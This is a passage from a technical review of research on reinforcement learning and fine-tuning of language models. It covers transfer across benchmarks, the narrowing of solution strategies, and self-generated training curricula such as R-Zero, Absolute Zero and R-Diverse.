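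After SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem, the model scored 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, far below random guessing. Either the scoring program couldn't find the model's answers or the model didn't get as far as giving them.

The paper has no direct test of formatting, but its scores show how much could depend on it. Four benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, a variant called MMLU-Pro+, a planning test and BIG-Bench Hard) supply 88% of RLVR's average gain. On the other eight, the average gain is 1.7 points. Leaving out just the two versions of MMLU-Pro changes the comparison between methods:

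| Model | All twelve benchmarks | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| SFT, one Qwen3-14B answer per problem | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, best mixture, one answer per problem | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| RLVR | 43.8 | 44.7 |

Most of RLVR's apparent advantage over well-chosen SFT data in this experiment comes from the two versions of MMLU-Pro. Without them, its lead over the best small mixture shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.2. The best mixture scored 21.3 on MMLU-Pro, about twice what guessing would give, but four of the seven small SFT datasets led to scores below 4. Formatting probably explains a good part of the transfer, though we can't tell exactly how much from these figures. To find out, a person or another model would have to read the answers.

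The same doubt applies to Huan and colleagues' result. HaluEval questions require a yes or no answer, so guessing would score about 50, but their SFT model scored 2.3. A score that far below chance suggests that the model stopped giving one-word answers, rather than that it lost knowledge. This would still break software that needs a yes or no, but it should be easier to fix than lost knowledge. A developer could include evolved prompts that require different forms of answer, and check whether scores recover before concluding that the model has forgotten anything.

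### The same problems, two models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' dataset to train two models with GRPO: Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model from Google. Each training step used 512 problems with 16 attempts at each, for 200 steps. These are some of the scores before and after:

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
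|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

Gemma's and Qwen's scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. A few of these differences are tiny, but those in planning, tool use and common sense are larger. The models differed in more than family, since Gemma had already been through instruction training and Qwen had not. Gemma also gained much less in mathematics, so it had less to transfer.

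Huan and colleagues also saw IFEval and HaluEval scores rise slightly after RLVR, while Cheng and colleagues, using the same Qwen base model, saw both fall by more than 6 points. Even before training, the model scored 10.7 on ACPBench in one paper and 54.3 in the other, a much bigger gap than most of the training effects. Claims about transfer evidently depend a lot on how the team sets up the test.

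One of the tool-use failures shows that a model can lose a point without losing an ability. The task was to request five facts about axolotls by calling a tool. Before training, Qwen made the correct call and stopped. After training, it made the same call, but then made up the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, which the marking program counted as wrong.

SFT on 40,000 solutions from Qwen3-32B lowered Gemma's scores on all 14 benchmarks and Qwen's on ten. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen was harmed less because the teacher came from its own family, which agrees with Hou and colleagues' finding about answers from a closely related model. But several of these scores are exactly zero, including both models' scores on HaluEval, so formatting probably contributed to the drops here as well.

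The team also added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training. Its score on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, rose from 23.6 with mathematics alone to 30.2, and its planning score rose from 66.1 to 72.1, but its IFEval score fell further, to 56.7. Such side effects are hard to forecast. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and used them to predict scores up to step 350. The curves predicted mathematics scores well but programming and planning scores less reliably.

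Most research on evolved prompts uses Qwen models, so a dataset may not have the same side effects on a different model. A small trial on the model being trained would be more informative than a published average.

### Fewer strategies per question

To see how the answers had changed, Cheng and colleagues took 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming and collected 16 answers to each from Qwen before and after RLVR. A language model described the strategy in each answer and grouped the answers that shared one. Two answers counted as using different strategies only if they represented the problem differently or relied on a different main idea.

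The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 0.38 to 0.78. On one programming question, the base model used binary search in eight answers, compared all pairs in six, and used a sorting-based method in two. After training, all 16 answers used binary search.

In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not have been new to the model, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

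A model that uses fewer strategies could solve fewer problems when it gets many attempts. To test this, the team sampled 1,024 answers per problem and calculated pass@1024.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| MATH-500 | 97.8 | 96.6 | 94.8 | 94.4 |
| CodeContests | 63.1 | 63.7 | 55.7 | 54.9 |
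| BoxNet | 34.0 | 51.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

Qwen's changes on AIME are very weak evidence. Each change comes from two problems, and on three of those four problems, one model gave between one and three correct answers out of 1,024 while the other gave none.

The increases on BoxNet, a planning task about moving boxes to their targets, are more convincing, at 17 and 14 extra problems solved out of 100. Gemma failed one of these problems all 1,024 times before training and solved it 749 times afterwards. But its pass@1 on BoxNet fell from 9.1 to 7.3, because it became less reliable on problems it could already solve.

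Programming shows the opposite pattern. When Qwen trained on mathematics and programming together, its pass@1 on CodeContests rose from 19.7 to 31.6, but its pass@1024 fell from 63.1 to 60.5. It solved 12 problems that the base model had not, but failed 22 that the base model had solved. One of those 22 was to compute the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model had solved it 375 times, in at least one case by sorting the list first. After training, all 1,024 programs were too slow.

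### A theorem about choosing strategies

Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a simplified model in which a language model first picks a strategy for a problem, then carries it out. RLVR makes the language model more likely to pick strategies that succeeded in training, and this tendency carries over to new problems that resemble the training problems.

For a new problem, let $M$ be the set of strategies that solve it. Let $S$ be the set with the most support from training. To find $S$, take each strategy in turn, add up the new problem's similarity to every training problem that the strategy solves, and keep whichever strategies have the highest total. If the model always carries out its chosen strategy correctly, its chance of success after training is

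$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability that the base model gives to a set of strategies. Training drops every strategy outside $S$ and leaves the proportions among the others unchanged.

Suppose that the base model picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the new problem needs B or C. Before training, it succeeds half the time. What happens next depends on which strategies the training problems favour:

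| Training favours | A | B | C | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, C is gone, and B's share of what remains is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The model may have improved a lot on its training problems, but it is now worse at this one. In the third row, the useless strategy is gone and the model always succeeds. The model has learned no new strategy in either case.

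SFT keeps only the strategies the teacher demonstrated, according to the corresponding theorem. If A and B both solve the training problems but the teacher always uses A, the last row shows the student's result. RLVR would have rewarded B as well, and the student would still succeed 37.5% of the time. The paper uses this difference to explain why SFT tends to cause more forgetting than RLVR.

Under this model, pass@1024 can also rise or fall. A strategy that works once in 2,000 attempts solves a problem within 1,024 attempts about 40% of the time. If training makes the strategy ten times as common, the chance rises to 99%, and if training removes it, the chance falls to zero. Again, the language model hasn't gained a strategy it lacked before.

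The theorem is useful for thinking about transfer, but it predicts less than it seems to. It assumes a fixed list of strategies and describes the end result if training ran to completion, whereas the real run only reduced the average number of strategies from 3.24 to 2.66. Cheng and colleagues also don't measure which strategies belong to $S$ for their benchmarks, so the theorem can fit either a gain or a loss on any test after the fact.

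The theorem implies that a harder evolved problem can be the wrong one to train on. If a rewrite adds three more steps of a kind the model already tends to use, training on it strengthens strategy A. A better rewrite would make the usual approach fail, as *BenchEvolver* does when it changes a program so that the old algorithm no longer suffices. This is an inference from a simplified model, but it suggests checking which strategies solve a batch of evolved problems as well as how often the student solves them.

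### Some subjects benefit more than others

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, compared transfer between four subjects. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time. The logic problems are about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles come from a collection of 36 types. The figures are changes in percentage points from the start to the end of training:

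| Trained on | Mathematics | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Mathematics scores improved almost as much after training on logic as after training on mathematics. Scores on logic and puzzles improved much more after training on the same kind of problem than after any other training. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a great deal of mathematics, so practice in any kind of reasoning could help it use what it had learned, but that it had seen few such puzzles. If so, a rise in mathematics scores after training on evolved programs is weak evidence of broad transfer, because mathematics may be the easiest subject to improve.

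The scores in the science column need the same caution as those on MMLU-Pro. The model started at about 10% and reached 19.6% after training on mathematics, still below the 25% expected from guessing. Much of that gain could come from the model giving a readable answer more often.

The order of training also mattered. Training on mathematics and then science gave scores of 83.3 in mathematics and 40.8 in science. The reverse order gave 77.8 and 25.4, so training on mathematics last removed much of the gain in science, although the model may have lost only the habit of answering multiple-choice questions, the format of all the science training problems. With three subjects, the worst order gave 78.2 in mathematics, 27.0 in science and 63.8 in logic, while mixing all three from the start gave 80.4, 40.0 and 95.4.

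These results come from one small model, but they support evolving problems in several subjects and training on them together, especially if one subject gains little from training on the others. A developer who has to train in stages should retest the earlier subjects after each stage.

### A strategy that disappears on harder problems

In the theorem, a model that has learned to prefer a good strategy keeps using it on similar problems. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, found a case where this fails. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to take a short function's code and an output, and find two inputs that produce that output. Suppose a function halves every digit and rounds down, and the output is 42. The 4 must come from 8 or 9 and the 2 from 4 or 5, so 84 and 95 are both correct.

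The model can solve such a problem by working backwards through the function, which Pang and Wang call derivation, or by guessing whole inputs and trying them out. RLVR taught it derivation. On functions it hadn't seen, with outputs as short as those in training, it used derivation 85% of the time and got about 90% right.

Pang and Wang then made the problems harder by asking for more solutions, lengthening the output, doing both, or using functions whose output differs in length from the input. On the last three kinds, the model used derivation less than half the time and often guessed input after input until it reached the token limit. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the only change was more solutions, but fell to 6% on the functions that change the length. The model had clearly learned a good strategy and earned its rewards legitimately, but it often stopped using that strategy when the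 problems changed.

The remedy was to mix in an equal number of problems with only one correct input, such as undoing a function that adds 3 to every digit. These were less like the test problems, which all ask for several solutions, and not clearly harder than the original training problems. But the share of derivation on the harder tests nearly doubled, and accuracy rose substantially. Pang and Wang attribute this to guessing rarely succeeding when only one answer is right, so that the rewards favour derivation more strongly.

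The model used derivation most often when trained on three single-answer problems for every original one, but it was less accurate than when trained on an equal mix because it had less practice at finding several solutions.

Cutting the limit on answer length from 8,000 tokens to 5,000 also increased derivation, as did forbidding certain digits in the answer. Both changes made the training problems harder. So difficulty helped when it made guessing less effective, but the single-answer problems had the same effect without being harder.

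There is some sign of transfer to ordinary mathematics. The model trained on the equal mix averaged 39.8 across six benchmarks, compared with 35.9 for the model trained only on the original problems and 35.1 before training. Most of the lead comes from three exams with 30 or 40 questions each, where it totals seven questions.

The experiment exposes a weakness in selecting evolved prompts by pass rate. Two problems that a model solves half the time appear equally useful for GRPO training, but one may reward a method that works on larger problems while the other rewards lucky guesses. A developer could favour rewrites whose answers are hard to guess, such as those that ask for an exact value instead of a choice between options. The developer could then test the trained model on longer versions of the same problems to see whether it still uses the method it learned.

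## How does a model set its own harder problems?

In most of the pipelines so far, the evolver stays the same while the student improves. EvoTD tries each new task on the current student, but o4-mini writes all the tasks and never learns which ones were useful. Task–harness co-evolution revises its prompts and skills as it runs, but not its models' weights. In a self-generated curriculum, the model being trained (or a copy of it) writes the problems, and reinforcement learning rewards it for getting the difficulty right. The questioner, which writes the problems, and the solver, which learns from them, then have to improve together.

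### One round of the loop

Papers have various names for the questioner, such as Challenger, proposer and generator, but the steps are similar:

1. The questioner writes some problems.
2. The solver attempts each one several times, which gives an estimate of its pass rate.
3. Training rewards the questioner for problems with a middling pass rate, so it writes more like them.
4. The questioner writes a new batch, a filter drops the problems that are too easy or too hard, and the solver trains on the rest.

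In the next round, the old kind of problem is easier for the solver, so the questioner has to write harder ones to earn the same reward. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) alternates five training steps for the questioner with ten for the solver, and the solver's accuracy drops sharply each time it gets new questions.

Counting successes requires knowing the right answer, and a newly invented problem doesn't come with a trustworthy one. The two best-known systems handle this differently.

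### R-Zero: answers by majority vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with a base model and no problems at all. They made two copies of the model and asked the questioner to invent mathematics problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the reference answer. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that match it, the questioner's reward is

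$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch. Five matching answers out of ten earn 1, seven earn 0.6 and ten earn nothing. Strictly speaking, $\hat{p}$ measures agreement rather than success, since ten identical wrong answers also give a value of 1.

After five training steps, the questioner writes 8,000 questions. The team keeps those with three to seven matching answers and trains the solver on them with GRPO for 15 steps. Three rounds raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 49.9 on seven mathematics benchmarks, and from 26.3 to 31.2 on three tests of general reasoning. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base went from 48.6 to 53.7 and from 32.0 to 34.5. (The abstract gives other gains for the 4B model, which don't match the paper's own tables.)

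After reinforcement learning on human-labelled mathematics problems, the 4B model scored 50.6, less than a point above its score with R-Zero. Running R-Zero first and then training on the human-labelled problems gave a score 2.35 points higher than training on those problems alone, so the two kinds of data were not simply substitutes.

### Absolute Zero: answers from running a program

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model write programs and used them to create three kinds of task, which EvoTD later borrowed. One kind asks for a program's output. Python checks the answers, so the method doesn't need voting.

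One model is both questioner and solver. It starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged. The prompt for a new task usually includes a few of the model's earlier tasks and a request for something different. Python runs each new program twice and rejects it if it crashes, gives two different results or uses packages that could do damage. The questioner's reward for a task is $1-s$, where $s$ is the solver's success rate, but it is zero when $s$ is 0 or 1. A task solved once in eight attempts therefore gives a reward of 0.875, and one solved seven times gives 0.125.

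| Model | Programming before | After | Mathematics before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |

Every training task was about a program, but mathematics scores improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points, far more than programming scores did. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with six models that other groups had trained on human-written programming problems. Those models' mathematics scores rose by only 0.65 points on average. The average exaggerates the contrast, because four of the six started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already scored 37.0 and had less room to improve. The two that started from the Coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, less than a third of Absolute Zero's gain from the same model.

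However, both final scores are only slightly above the Instruct model's 37.0. Ordinary instruction training would probably have produced some of the same gain, for example by teaching the model to give answers in the expected form. The gain in mathematics grew with the size of the Coder model, from 7.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 22.8 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker starting point, rose only from 3.4 to 6.8, and some of its reasoning contained worrying text.

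### How hard should the problems be?

Absolute Zero pays most for the hardest problems that the solver can still solve, while R-Zero pays most for those it solves half the time. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, also put the peak at one half, but with a more forgiving curve around it. For a pass rate $p$, their reward is

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(p(1-p) - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, moved the peak to 75%. The differences are large, as these rewards for eight attempts show (leaving out adjustments for variety):

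| Successful attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE | Mishra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues tried several of these rewards in their own system. The average score was 44.9 with their reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's, 41.4 with a reward that was the same for every problem solved sometimes but not always, and 40.7 with Absolute Zero's. The gap between the top two is small enough to be noise. Absolute Zero's reward, which is highest for the hardest problems, may have done worst because the system had no Python to check the answers. Without that check, a problem "solved" once in eight attempts may just have a wrong reference answer that one faulty attempt happened to match.

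Mishra's higher target loses little of GRPO's training signal. Bay and Yearick's formula gives a multiplier of 0.43 when six of eight answers are right, compared with 0.5 when four are right. When a vote decides which answer counts as right, a larger majority should also be more reliable.

### Documents, real problems and an archive

When the same model writes and solves the questions, both roles draw on the same knowledge, which limits how unfamiliar the questions can be to the solver. In SPICE, a single model plays both roles, but only the questioner's input includes a passage from one of 20,000 documents. Given a passage on the sizes of the Sun and Moon, the questioner at first generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later in training, it generated a question from the same passage about how far an alien planet must be from its star if a moon of a certain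 size exactly covers the star, which requires a calculation with ratios.

Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 35.8 before training, 40.7 after training without documents and 43.9 after training with them, so the documents accounted for about 3 of the 8 points it gained in this comparison. The choice of documents also affected which subjects improved.

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
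| (before training) | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| Mathematical only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| General only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

*D²Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the questioner real problems as examples. In each round, the solver attempts about 7,000 problems, and the moderately difficult ones become anchors. The questioner receives an anchor with its solution and writes a new problem of similar difficulty, and the solver trains on both the anchors and the new problems. Three rounds used fewer than 2,000 anchors and raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics score to 51.4. The score was 48.7 without the generated problems and 49.3 with ordinary training on 19,000 real problems. The method isn't entirely self-taught, because GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, checks the answers that the solver votes for.

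*DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) stays closest to Evol-Instruct. It fills an archive with school mathematics problems and has the model in training rewrite them. The model can change the setting, add an irrelevant sentence or change the mathematics. One seed problem is to find how long a fog bank takes to cross a city at a constant speed, and the answer is 2,048 minutes. In a rewritten version, the fog slows to half its initial speed on the way, and the answer is 384 minutes. A rewrite enters the archive only if its $p(1-p)$ is higher than that of the problem it would replace. Unlike the questioners above, the rewriter gets no reward of its own and changes only because the same model is trained as the solver.

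On a harder version of the school problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 77.4 before training, 63.4 after RLVR on the unevolved problems and 83.7 after RLVR on problems evolved with all three kinds of rewrite. On MATH-500, which is less similar to the training problems, the scores were 68.0, 62.6 and 69.6, each with a margin of error of about 4 points. Evolving the problems clearly helped on problems similar to the training set, but on MATH-500 it may only have prevented the drop seen with unevolved problems.

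Röpke and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini check the problems. It judged 43.7% of those from the untrained model invalid, and 36.6% of those from the trained one. For the untrained model, problems with a higher $p(1-p)$ were less likely to be invalid, so the score helped filter out invalid problems. After training, problems with a higher score were more likely to be invalid. A stronger solver gets most valid problems right every time, so a larger share of the problems that still give mixed results are invalid.

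### Rewarding problems for what they teach

A reward for difficulty can't tell a hard problem from a broken one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSER*, replaced it with an estimate of how much each problem would help the solver:

1. The solver attempts 800 real science questions with known answers. From the results, the team calculates the direction in which its parameters should move to do better on them.
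2. The questioner reads textbook passages on astronomy, biochemistry, geography and physics, and writes questions with answers.
3. The solver attempts each new question eight times, and the team calculates how training on that question alone would move the parameters.
4. The questioner's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

In symbols,

$$s = \cos\left(g_{\text{real}},\ \Gamma_{\text{new}}\right)$$

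where $g_{\text{real}}$ is the direction from the real questions and $\Gamma_{\text{new}}$ the direction from the new one. A positive score means that training on the new question should improve the solver on the real ones, and a negative score means that it should do harm. A confusing question, or one with a wrong answer, may still look difficult, but it is less likely to push the solver the right way. The solver never trains on the 800 real questions themselves.

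Some evidence suggests that the questions got harder but remained valid. Chen and colleagues gave questions from different stages of training to Qwen3-8B-Base and the much stronger GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's lead grew from 5.0 to 13.6 points, which wouldn't happen if the added difficulty came from wrong reference answers.

The team also tested medicine and coding, which the 800 questions didn't target. INFUSER's figures are means and standard deviations over three training runs, and the other methods' figures each come from a single run.

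| Method | Medical, 4B | Coding, 4B | Medical, 8B | Coding, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.2 | 45.5 | 39.3 | 50.6 |
| R-Zero | 36.8 | 47.7 | 40.2 | 52.6 |
| Absolute Zero | 36.1 | 47.5 | 39.9 | 53.2 |
| INFUSER | 36.3 ± 0.5 | 48.6 ± 0.6 | 40.5 ± 0.4 | 53.3 ± 0.5 |

INFUSER scored 1.2 to 3.2 points higher than the untrained models, a gain much larger than the variation between runs. It beat the older methods by at most about a point, and R-Zero did better in medicine with the smaller model. In these two subjects, a more complex reward made little difference.

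The 800 real questions may explain much of INFUSER's gain in science. When the team trained the 8B solver directly on them, it memorised many of the answers but still scored 38.4 on 9,038 other questions from the same source, compared with 39.2 for INFUSER.

### Does the questioner need to learn?

The papers on R-Zero, Absolute Zero, SPICE and INFUSER each include a run in which the questioner writes problems but is not trained to write them. In SPICE, the solver improved more slowly in that run. The table shows the results for the other three systems. The scores are averages over different benchmarks for each system, so they are comparable only within a row.

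| System | Before training | Questioner not trained | Questioner trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, 8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero, 7B | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| INFUSER, 4B | 29.0 | 33.2 | 33.5 |

Training the questioner helped in all four rows, but in three of them most of the gain came without that training. In Absolute Zero, the questioner shares its weights with the solver, so it changes somewhat even when only the solver is trained. INFUSER's 8B model is an exception, at least in mathematics and physics, where it gained 7.2 points with a trained questioner and 2.6 with a fixed one. Its results in those subjects also varied most between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.8.

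A larger fixed model can write the problems instead. In SPICE, the 4B solver averaged 44.9 when it learned to write its own problems and 43.0 when Qwen3-32B wrote them. In INFUSER, a fixed 32B questioner was better than the trained 8B one for medicine and general reasoning, but worse for mathematics and coding. A developer could reasonably start with an untrained questioner and train it only if the solver stops improving.

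### When the vote is wrong

The systems also differ in where the reference answers come from:

| System | Material from outside | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | None | Solver's vote |
| Absolute Zero | Python | Running the program |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | Questioner, from the document |
| D²Evo | Under 2,000 real problems | Solver's vote, checked by GPT-5.2 |
| DéjàQ | Archive of school problems | Kept from the seed or worked out by the model |
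| INFUSER | Textbook passages, 800 real questions | Questioner, from the passage |

R-Zero has no outside check on the solver's vote. The vote is right only if the solver's most common answer is right, which becomes less likely as the problems get harder. If the solver reaches the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer, and GRPO then reinforces the mistake. In the terms of Yang and colleagues, every wrong label from a vote is "active", because the solver itself produced it.

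Huang and colleagues measured how often the vote was right by comparing it with answers from GPT-4o and, in a separate analysis, from Gemini. They also tested a version of R-Zero in which one model plays both roles. These are the results for the 4B model:

| Round | Vote correct (GPT-4o) | Vote correct (Gemini) | Mathematics score | Vote correct, one model (Gemini) | Mathematics score, one model |
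|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

The two judges differ by 8 to 14 points, so the exact accuracy is uncertain. They probably also make more mistakes on harder problems, which would exaggerate the decline. But even GPT-4o, the more lenient judge, marked 31% of the labels wrong in the second round and 37% in the third. Both figures are above the level of about 30% at which results began to worsen in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, which tested the same kind of error.

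R-Zero's filter drops questions on which only one or two answers agree, which are often ambiguous, but it also drops those with eight or more matching answers, where the vote should give the most reliable labels. Still, removing the filter lowered the mathematics average from 49.1 to 47.4 and the general average from 31.2 to 26.7.

Zhang and colleagues report the opposite trend for D²Evo. The vote matched GPT-5.2's answers for 64.5% of the questions in the first round, 70.8% in the second and 76.5% in the third. However, they had the final solver vote on the questions from every round, so the increase suggests that the questions became clearer, or better suited to that solver. It doesn't show how accurate the labels were when the solver trained on them.

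Newer systems try to make the vote less dependent on one model's mistakes. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) pools the answers of several variants of the solver and also rewards the questioner for problems the variants disagree on. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role.

### How long the gains last

The first round of training raised the mathematics average of R-Zero's 4B model by 5.5 points. The next two rounds together added 1.1 points, and the fourth lowered it by 2.6. A 0.6B model performed best after one round.

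Wrong labels explain only part of the decline. The 0.6B model started to get worse when about 71% of its labels were right, while the 4B model kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that a loss of variety in the model's own data also contributed.

The R-Zero paper found that larger models kept improving for longer, but Zhang and colleagues did not see this when they reran the method. Their 4B model scored 47.2, 46.8 and 46.9 after successive rounds, and their 8B model scored 51.9, 51.3 and 50.4, so both did best after the first round.

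Systems with outside material or a reliable check have kept improving for longer. After 200 training steps, Absolute Zero's 7B and 14B models were still improving on tasks like those they trained on, though the 3B model had levelled off. D²Evo's mathematics average rose in every round, from 48.5 to 49.6 to 51.4 with the 4B model and from 52.5 to 53.9 to 55.3 with the 8B model. When Zhang and colleagues stopped after three rounds, only about 100 of the real problems were still of medium difficulty for the 4B model, compared with about 1,000 in the first round, so D²Evo might soon have needed more real problems.

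## Do self-generated curricula narrow what a model asks and how it solves?

R-Zero stopped improving after a few rounds, and Huang and colleagues suspected that a loss of variety was part of the cause. That could mean that the questioner writes fewer kinds of question (curriculum collapse) or that the solver uses fewer methods on each question. Either can happen without the other. For example, a solver could apply the same method to a very varied set of problems. Papers on self-generated curricula mostly measure the questions, and often assume that the solver's behaviour narrows too.

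### Why a questioner repeats itself

R-Zero's questioner gets the highest reward when half of the solver's answers agree. Suppose it generates a type of question that often produces this split, such as asking for the smallest $n$ at which one polynomial divides another. Changing the polynomials gives a new question with about the same reward. A question on an unfamiliar topic is more likely to be too easy or too hard, so its average reward is lower. GRPO makes questions with above-average rewards more likely, so polynomial questions fill more of each batch.

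This should correct itself, because the solver learns to answer the questions and they stop earning a reward. The correction can fail if the solver's answers to a question stay divided, for instance because the question has no right answer. Mishra prints five near-identical polynomial questions from a run of R-Zero. One asks for the smallest positive $n$ for which $x^n+1$ is divisible by $x^2+x+1$. No such $n$ exists, because at a root of $x^2+x+1$ every power of $x$ is a cube root of 1, and $-1$ is not a cube root of 1.

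R-Zero penalizes repetition by grouping similarly worded questions within a batch. It measures similarity with BLEU, a score based on shared runs of words. Each question then loses a reward equal to its group's share of the batch. If 40% of a batch is the same question in similar words, each version loses 0.4. If the wording of those versions varies enough that they fall into 22 equal groups, each loses less than 0.02.

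Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found a split of this kind. They had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, sort 200 questions from R-Zero's fifth round by their mathematical structure and what they asked for. The three largest types made up 59.5% of the sample, and grouping by BLEU had split the largest type across 22 groups. In a similar analysis of every round, the share of the five largest types rose from 17% in the first round to 69% in the fifth. One model decided which questions counted as the same, but borderline cases are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

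### The diversity illusion

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, call this problem the "diversity illusion". As R-Zero trains, its repetition penalty falls while actual repetition rises. They give two reasons. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the questioner can return to a type of question it used in an earlier round. It also compares words, so it misses questions that are worded differently but need the same steps.

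To measure repetition, they found the three earlier questions most similar to each new one and asked GPT-4o whether the new question was equivalent to them. In R-Zero, the share of duplicates was already high at 71% and rose to 84%. Some rise would be expected even if the questioner never changed, because the pool of earlier questions grows every round. With R-Diverse, the share fell from 59% to 53% despite the growing pool.

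R-Diverse has a remedy for each problem. To discourage returns to old questions, it stores a numerical vector for every earlier question that passed the difficulty filter. A new question incurs a penalty for being too close to any one of them, or to all of them on average:

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{max similarity} - 0.5\right]_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{mean similarity} - 0.25\right]_+$$

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. A question with a similarity of 0.9 to its nearest predecessor and 0.35 on average gets a penalty of 0.25. Also, 30% of the solver's training questions come from earlier rounds, so that it doesn't forget them.

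A coding model translates each question into a short Python function with generic variable names, and the vector is computed from this code rather than the question's wording. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits can then produce nearly the same program as one about cars and wheels.

The following are mathematics averages for Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| R-Zero | 49.1 |
| R-Diverse | 52.6 |
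| Without the memory of earlier questions | 49.6 |
| With the memory penalty, but no old questions in training | 51.2 |
| Without the translation into code | 50.8 |

R-Diverse was still improving in the fifth round, by which time R-Zero had fallen to 42.9. But the later rounds helped only in mathematics. The average on three general reasoning tests was 31.5 after three rounds and 31.4 after five.

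R-Diverse's lead over R-Zero was much smaller when another group ran both systems. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li and colleagues took the best of five rounds for each and got 49.8 for R-Diverse and 49.1 for R-Zero, a lead of 0.7 points instead of 3.5. They also ran *OCNR* (2026), which scored 49.6. It too is meant to counter a shrinking range of familiar problems, and it does so by rewarding questions that a detector trained on past problems does not recognise.

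### Prism: keeping count of the topics

R-Diverse pushes the questioner away from where it has been. Prism, Mishra's system, also gives it a fixed map of where it could go:

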